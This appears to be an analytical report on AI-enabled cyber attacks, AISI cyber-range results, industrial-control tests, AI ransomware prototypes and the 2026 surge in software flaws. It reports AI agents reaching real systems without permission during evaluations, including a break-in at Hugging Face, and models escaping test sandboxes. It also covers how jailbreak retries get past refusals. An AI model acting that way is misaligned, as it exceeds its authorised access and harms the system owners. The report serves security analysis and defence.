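Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 account because it contained almost no technical evidence that others could check. The 2026 report does name malware and list internet addresses that the attackers used, so other companies can search their own records for them. Microsoft had independently described the Russian group's method of reaching targets through hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic does not name most victims, and outsiders cannot read the conversations it used to estimate how much of the work AI did.

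The companies also profit from the subject. Sysdig sells security software, and a "first" brings it publicity. ITPro was sceptical of Sysdig's claim and pointed out that the attack still needed a human. Google uses the same report to promote its AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. A story about criminals using an AI company's product embarrasses the company but also advertises the product's capabilities. Commercial interest is more likely to distort words such as "autonomous" and "first" than a count of encrypted items, so the specific details deserve more trust than the headlines.

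Criminals also exaggerate. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as a purpose-built private AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

Success rates are another reason for doubt. The Chinese campaign of 2025 got into only a handful of its thirty or so targets, and the JadePuffer agent lost the key to the data it was holding for ransom. But a low success rate matters less when an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker with an independent 5% chance at each of 30 targets would have about a 79% chance of getting into at least one. The activist's success rate of 14 out of 42 is much higher than 5%, although Anthropic chose to publish the case because it was remarkable.

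This selection affects all the evidence. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", so they show what some attackers can do but give little indication of how many do it. The companies also miss a lot because each mainly sees the use of its own models, and none can see a criminal running an open model on a private computer. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber operations, so the published cases may understate what attackers could do with the best AI now available.

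Nobody has measured how the same attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic calls the difference "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. Its statement that, until recently, these campaigns would have needed many skilled people is an expert opinion. That opinion is plausible for the theft of 2,100 login tokens in 34 hours, but less so for phishing, which criminals automated long ago.

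The NCSC and Anthropic also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can rewrite malware faster than security firms can learn to recognise it. Martin reported that the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who control their own systems and can change them. Anthropic's argument is strongest for products that look for known malicious code. Rewriting malware does not help an attacker who needs a second login code or cannot reach the control equipment from the internet. But only organisations that have taken such measures have the advantage the NCSC describes.

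### Why ransomware and sabotage need different evidence

A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to get paid. It leaves a note, locks files or posts stolen data online, so investigators can usually confirm that an attack took place even if they cannot tell who wrote the code. A state preparing for sabotage wants to stay hidden, so its hackers may enter a power company's network, take nothing and wait for years.

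In June 2026, Horne said hostile states were already "pre-positioning", or gaining footholds in the technology behind infrastructure, which could let them cause mass disruption in a conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign that got into US infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026).

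| | Criminal ransomware | State preparation for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sign | A ransom demand, locked files or leaked data | Often none |
| Evidence of purpose | The demand itself | The choice of target, long-term access with little theft, and secret intelligence |
| Who might see the AI | AI companies, if the gang uses their models | Perhaps only the state, if it runs its own models |
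| If nobody reports a case | Some evidence that attacks are rare | Very weak evidence, because success means staying hidden |

Breaking into a water company's network doesn't prove that an intruder plans to cause damage, because a spy who wants to read the company's emails and a saboteur who wants to reach its pumps might begin in the same way. Investigators learn more from where the intruder goes next. Someone who ignores customer records and studies the control systems probably isn't after money, but could still be gathering information without any order to attack. To judge intent, analysts need intercepted messages, human sources or a pattern across many victims.

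The attack on Polish energy sites showed that a state may use such access to attack, but the suspected use of AI there involved malware at a manufacturing company. The Russian and Chinese cases that Anthropic reported mainly involve stealing information. No published case shows a state using AI to prepare sabotage in Britain, so Horne's judgement about China's intent depends on intelligence that the public cannot see.

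The two threats also need to be scored separately. The ransomware forecast could be wrong even if China used AI to hide in every British power company until 2029. A criminal attack that fulfilled the forecast would not be evidence about China's plans.

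## Tests of what AI can do in an attack

Two OpenAI models can take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help, and the faster one typically needs less than a day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced this on 1 December 2026, four weeks after the NCSC launched its Review. In another laboratory, AI agents reached industrial equipment and moved it. But most of the test networks had nobody defending them, and AISI ran its December test with the models' safeguards off. A ransomware gang may therefore be able to do less with the models at present than these results suggest.

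### Puzzles, ranges and trials with people

The simplest test is a puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge. Researchers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Software can mark the answers, so researchers can easily run hundreds of these puzzles, but each one tests only a few skills in isolation.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. This is much harder because the model can fail at any step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the whole attack only about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden leap in ability on a range.

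Neither design measures how much AI helps a person. Researchers can measure this with a human-uplift trial, in which they randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model and compare the results. These trials need many volunteers. If 2 of 20 volunteers broke into a test system without AI and 6 of 20 did so with it, AI would seem to have tripled the success rate. But even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 24% of the time.

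*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI did not measure how much the models in its December test could help a human attacker. That leaves a gap in the evidence for the NCSC's forecast, because a ransomware gang would probably combine AI with its own people rather than leave the whole attack to an agent.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range *The Last Ones* simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with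 16 for the next best model.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the improvement is real. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about 37% of the time.

The December result is much clearer. AISI spent five months with the security company SpecterOps designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. The NCSC reviewed the design. Despite its name, the range simulates the network of a commercial research company, not a power grid. It has separate zones for office work, administration and research, and software on each computer that looks for intruders. The model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research zone.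 An intruder with that much control could usually lock the computers there for ransom.

AISI deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has none, so the models had to find a route that its designers had not intended. Zorz adds that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

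| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
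| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row on this range. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate is probably above 78%.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A gang could use one $500,000 ransom to pay for nearly 3,000 attempts at $168 each, if it had access to such a model without its safeguards.

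AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded the same week with a blog post by Haigh about a "major step change", and urged organisations to reassess their risks. The forecast of 3 November came before this announcement, but the NCSC had helped with the range and may have had some idea of what was coming.

### How fast the scores have risen

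According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level puzzles in spring 2024, and no model could solve an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means multiplying by about 2.8 each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means multiplying by about 5.9 each year.

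Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At one doubling every 4.7 months, progress from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. But well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's puzzles rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. These puzzles had become too easy to measure the best models' ability.

The estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles, relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and has very few long puzzles. However, leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research group METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

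*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disputes that there was a sudden jump. It says recent gains are in line with long-term trends. It gives the example of researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and were largely correct.

That example is weak evidence against an acceleration in hacking ability. Scores cannot rise above 100%, so the test would show little difference between fast and very fast progress near the top. But the Forum is right that steady improvement can have abrupt effects. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it in every completed run. That could happen even if the new model were only moderately better at each of many steps.

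The dispute matters less for the NCSC's forecast than it might seem, because even at the slowest of these rates, a doubling every 8 months, the length of task models can handle would grow roughly ninefold between November 2026 and the end of 2028.

### Attacks on industrial control equipment

AISI's range *Cooling Tower* is the most directly relevant to critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed every attempt. AISI warned against treating this as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and was never properly tested on the industrial part.

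The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result shows that an AI model can complete such an attack alone on a simulated network that has no active defenders and that the model can access from the start.

Later tests by companies produced higher success rates. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and government contractor, tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

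Sixteen minutes is alarming because an operator might need longer just to call the right engineer. But the timing started after the break-in, so the 16 minutes do not cover a whole attack. Booz Allen also chose the equipment and the objectives, and it sells cyber security services. The perfect score in its test cannot be compared directly with the 3 out of 10 on *Cooling Tower*.

The security company Frenos tested planning instead. In nearly 17,000 tests, its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out how an attacker could reach particular goals. The tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, gives the success rates:

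| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so nobody can check why some advanced ones did badly. They may have lacked the skill or refused some of the requests. The third row is the most relevant to criminals, because developers cannot cut off the users of a downloadable model, and 36.2% is already high enough to be useful to someone who can try again.

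A plan is still far from an attack, because somebody has to carry it out on equipment that may differ from its documentation. But Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt might disrupt a service. A clumsy agent that might achieve nothing on an office network could accidentally stop a pump at a water treatment works.

Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that, in researchers' tests, Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and motors. Water utilities are among the organisations that use the tested controllers.

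A gang could fulfil the NCSC's ransomware forecast without reaching any such equipment, so *Zero Energy* is at least as relevant as the industrial tests to whether the forecast comes true. The industrial tests are more useful for judging how bad an attack could be.

### What AI companies report about their own models

OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to receive that rating. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model qualifies if it can independently develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and execute an entire attack on a difficult target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

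AISI said its results supported the rating. *Zero Energy* fits the second description fairly well, although the models started with access to the network. Evidence for the first description comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less at the same price per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge.

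Anthropic publishes test results in a system card, a document that accompanies each new model. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still far behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, at exploiting them. Opus 5 had no special training for cyber tasks, so its skill probably came from general improvements. This suggests that developers cannot easily build a model that is excellent at programming but useless for hacking.

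By September, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which is even better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of sealed test environments, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Safeguards greatly limit the cyber capabilities available to the public. In June Anthropic said that Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber tasks and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as exploit development.

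OpenAI relies partly on training its models to refuse requests for forbidden cyber help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain such help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and is stricter with those it considers risky, and would usually need more than one answer to carry out a whole attack.

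### The university prototype of AI ransomware

The closest laboratory match to the NCSC's forecast is PromptLock, a research prototype from New York University that is more than a year old. The security company ESET gave it that name in August 2025, when it announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program was identified as academic research only after that announcement.

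*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish. The program contains instructions in ordinary English instead of finished malicious code. A model writes the code while the program runs, so each copy can differ and adapt to the computer it is on. The system surveyed its target, produced the harmful code and wrote an extortion message tailored to the victim, without human involvement.

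The prototype is AI-powered in the narrow sense, because it uses a model during the attack. The researchers used openly available models, so an attacker who copied the idea would not need an account that a company could close. They also recorded how the program behaved on a computer, to help defenders recognise similar software.

*Ransomware 3.0* shows that the parts work together, but it does not measure how well such software would do against a real organisation. It also does not show that a gang would earn more with this software than with ordinary ransomware, and earnings are a better guide to whether gangs will adopt it.

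Real attackers have since used each half of the idea separately. PROMPTSTEAL queried a model while it ran, and the JadePuffer agent encrypted a victim's data. Together with the prototype, these cases show that the narrow version of the forecast is technically possible. The remaining doubt is whether criminals will find it worthwhile.

### Why real targets may be harder

The most important thing missing from AISI's ranges is a human security team. *Zero Energy* had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching for alarms or responding to them. On the earlier ranges, models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In a company with a good security team, an agent that spent 15 hours experimenting on the network might be noticed within the first hour.

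Several other conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although many real organisations are at least that far behind. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more directly than AISI had planned, without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI could measure the mistake's effect by correcting it and repeating the test.

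Other differences could make a real network easier to attack. *Zero Energy* was small and new, with no forgotten servers, no old equipment and no staff to deceive. Horne complains about these weaknesses, and a hospital or water company may have all of them. *Zero Energy* also had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which add both protection and ways in.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when an automated defender changed the network's settings during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The defender stopped every attack in several military-style networks. The company was promoting its own software, but the result suggests that scores from undefended ranges can greatly exaggerate an attacker's chances.

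Many organisations could not easily copy that defence. An automated defender that wrongly closes a connection on a test network does no harm, but the same mistake in a hospital may cut doctors off from their records. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The NCSC's later statement that defenders keep a "structural advantage" is compatible with this only if defenders eventually use that advantage.

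AISI also used several advanced models to search a working copy of its own research platform for faults. In two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real ones. The models had AISI's help, so the exercise shows that they can find faults in real systems but not that they could have broken in from outside.

Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems without permission during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In July, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had attributed the intrusion to autonomous AI in a disclosure summarised by the SANS Institute.

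### Why attackers may do better than the tests suggest

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model can use in a test, but a state or a rich gang could pay for more. When AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per puzzle so that it can compare old and new models fairly. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length. On its earlier ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

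Better tools around the model would also help. AISI and Frenos both used fairly simple software to guide their models, and a co-founder of Frenos said a more capable setup could have given them "more of an edge". AISI also expects that a person steering the agent could improve its results. That person might notice that it was wasting hours on a dead end, or give it a stolen password so that it wouldn't need to break in.

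Published test results also lag behind the technology. AISI has published *Zero Energy* results only for OpenAI's models, so there are none yet for Mythos 5.2, though it plans to test other companies' models. Developers test their strongest models privately before release, and a foreign state with its own AI programme would have no reason to publish its scores.

Criminals, by contrast, mostly have to use weaker models or get past the safeguards on stronger ones. This may partly explain why the real attacks the NCSC describes are much less dramatic than AISI's results. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September exploited only familiar weaknesses. A gang has little need for a model that can defeat a hardened network if it can get into a water company through an old, unpatched server.

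## Counts of software flaws found, fixed and exploited

By mid-November 2026, researchers and software makers had published more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and AI had helped to find most of them. Attackers are exploiting more flaws too, but by most counts that number has grown roughly half as fast. The figures strongly support Horne's claim that AI is exposing old weaknesses on a vast scale, but only moderately support his expectation that a surge in attacks will follow. They cover the whole world, so they reveal little about British infrastructure, where some important equipment never gets a patch.

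### The race between patching and attacking

A flaw usually begins as a programmer's mistake and may go unnoticed for decades. An attacker who finds it keeps it secret and uses it. A well-meaning researcher reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the researcher may publish the details. The maker checks the report, writes a patch and releases it. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch.

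After the release, organisations need to update before attackers find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. If the new version refuses any username longer than 64 characters, for example, an attacker will guess that longer ones did something harmful in the old version, and try them on organisations that have not updated. Security researchers call a flaw with a published patch an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day. Node2Shell, a critical flaw in the programming platforms Node.js and .NET, was an n-day. *Node2Shell* (Claessens, 2026) reports that patches were already available when news of attacks came in October 2026.

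AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Language models are also good at tedious reading, such as comparing two versions of a program. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI for such comparisons than to discover zero-days. Installation has probably changed least, because an organisation may still have to test the update, agree a time with users and restart the system.

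An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a company installs updates every 30 days and patches come out at random times. If attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into a working attack, the company is exposed after a third of patches, and the average exposure across all patches is 1.7 days. If AI cuts the 20 days to two and the company keeps the same update schedule, it is exposed after 93% of patches and the average rises to 13 days.

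Legacy systems that no longer get patches stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them. An old version often contains the same flaw as the current one, so attackers can learn how to break into the old version by studying a patch for the current one.

In operational technology, engineers may be able to install a patch only when the pump or furnace stops, perhaps once a year. On the same assumptions, a plant that updates every 365 days is exposed for an average of 163 days per patch if attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, and 181 days if they need two. Faster attackers make little difference to a plant that was already exposed for months. An increase in the number of flaws, or in the number of people able to exploit them, would be a greater danger.

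### How the count doubled

Most counts use Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international system that gives each publicly known flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and the website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

Few people expected this. In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of incident response teams, gave a median forecast of 59,427 for the year. Its 90% range, from 30,012 to 117,673, was wide enough to include the mid-November total. At the year's average pace, 2026 would end with about 115,000. But Google's monthly count doubled between January and August, so the final figure could well exceed that range.

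*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help. This is an estimate, because CVE records rarely state how a flaw was found. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity combined two lists of flaws explicitly credited to AI and found only 1,061, equivalent to about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

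Microsoft's figures make the larger estimate easier to believe. Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, calculated that Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The September update covered 975 flaws and the October update covered 1,415, about fourteen times the earlier average. Krebs on Security reported in October that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) also attributes the surge to the powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI released earlier in the year.

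More flaws now get CVE numbers partly because more organisations are allowed to issue them, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation. But the number of these organisations has been rising for years, so it could hardly explain a sudden doubling.

### Why so few of Anthropic's findings have a fix

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can search critical software for flaws. Anthropic itself reports some of the flaws to open-source projects and lists those in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger as of 2 November.

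| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, including those not yet public | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to the developers | 193 |
| – reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to developers were marked fixed. In the eight weeks before the update that gave this figure, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

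The ledger understates the project's usefulness. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. By 30 November Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which left about seven in eight without a confirmed patch. Faster work alone could hardly have tripled the number of fixes in four weeks, so the earlier count was probably out of date.

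The bottleneck is human review. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who had asked to receive everything, leaving them to do the checking.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, a false alarm rate of 56%, and that six were minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. Curl may be an unusually hard case, because researchers have searched its code for years, but false alarms still take developers' time away from real flaws.

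While a reported flaw waits for a fix, an attacker with a similar model may find it too. Anthropic is therefore cutting its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that several people will discover the same flaw. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others are already finding the same flaws first.

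If an attacker has a 5% chance each month of independently finding a given flaw, the risk over three months is about 14%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 15%, the three-month risk becomes about 39%. A one-month deadline would reduce it to 15%, but only if the developers can meet it. If they can't, the researcher must either publish an unfixed flaw or let the deadline pass. According to Garrity, by July Anthropic had let more than 150 findings pass their deadline without publishing them.

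### Whether attackers are exploiting more flaws

VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws with evidence that attackers have used them. It says that in 2026 the number of flaws it adds has held at about 1.4% of the number of new CVEs. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws rises with the number of new CVEs. If the share had also been 1.4% in 2025, attackers would have exploited about 670 flaws that year and about 1,400 in 2026 up to mid-November, so both counts would have doubled.

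The share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 exploited flaws for that year, or about 1.8% of new CVEs. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had listed 1,363 for 2026 by 13 November. That is already 54% more than in all of 2025.

Other organisations apply different standards of evidence and get smaller numbers. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig. The table shows part-year figures as yearly rates.

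| What is counted | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | +134% |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 884 | 1,363 by 13 November | +78% |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August | +67% |

A third catalogue of exploited flaws, from the US cyber security agency CISA, grew more slowly still. Hinton reports that Talos found additions to it rose 37% in a year, while new CVEs rose 105%.

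The 1.4% compares everything VulnCheck added to its catalogue in a period, including old flaws, with the CVEs published in that period, so it is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw. Attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, by the end of that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. More than half of the 884 that VulnCheck listed must therefore have been older, which fits Horne's complaint about weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. Attackers may not exploit flaws published in 2026 until a year or more later, so the share could still rise.

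More worryingly, the list of exploited flaws grew faster later in 2026. VulnCheck listed 495 in the first half of the year, or 2.7 a day. To reach 1,363 by 13 November, it must have added 868 in the next four and a half months, or 6.4 a day. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 after eight months, so most of the jump would have come since September.

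If the jump is real, it is the best public evidence that the surge Horne predicted has begun, and it would match the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. But a change that large in ten weeks may partly reflect how VulnCheck counts. For example, the November figure could include old attacks that VulnCheck catalogued late. The experts Martin cited in early November also had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

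These catalogues list each exploited flaw once, whether attackers use it against one organisation or ten thousand, so the number of attacks could rise sharply while the number of exploited flaws barely changes. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. An attack using one of these flaws might take down a water company's public website, but those systems don't control its pumps.

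### How soon attacks follow disclosure

VulnCheck's median delay between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This is much longer than the "days" that the NCSC described in May 2025, but both can be right because attackers exploit the most useful flaws almost immediately and take months over the rest. According to Cornelißen, the security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks for which a sample exploit was publicly available began within 48 hours of the sample's release.

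Whether attackers have become faster is less clear. Garrity found that they exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. The share of exploited flaws they used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. That share should have risen if AI were already producing many more zero-days.

The median could also fall even if attackers got no faster. When twice as many flaws come out, attackers have more new ones to choose from, so the average exploited flaw is younger. AI has also made the counts noisier. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025 and found that much of the AI-generated sample code among them did not work or was fake.

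Organisations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to a finding by the ratings company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. That figure and the 80-day median come from different data, but they suggest that attackers would exploit flaws before many organisations patched them, even without further help from AI.

### The "patch wave" and the cost of haste

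The NCSC warned of a wave of software patches before most of them arrived. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) that skilled people using AI could exploit the world's technical debt "at scale and at pace". National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reported that the agency expected a "forced correction", in which software makers would have to fix decades of mistakes in a short time and their customers would have to install the fixes.

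The NCSC advises organisations to patch anything attackers can reach from the internet first, then their most important security systems. They should turn on automatic updates wherever they can and "update by default" elsewhere, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw in an internet-facing system, the organisation should patch it immediately.

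CISA has ordered US federal agencies to follow similar priorities. Under its June 2026 directive, an agency must consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to install the fix and must also check for signs of an intruder. The NCSC can only recommend that organisations act this quickly.

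Where no patch exists, organisations need other measures. Whitehouse wrote that they must replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially if it is exposed to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Lionel Litty, head of security at Menlo Security, told Computer Weekly that organisations also need containment technologies, which limit what an intruder can reach. Disconnecting an old pump controller from the internet may be the only quick way to protect it.

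Installing more updates also raises the risk of breaking something. Suppose each update has an independent 0.5% chance of causing an outage. A hospital that installs 40 updates a year would have an 18% chance of at least one outage that year, and a hospital that installs 80 would have a 33% chance. The real increase may be smaller, because Microsoft bundles hundreds of fixes into one update, but a larger bundle is harder to test.

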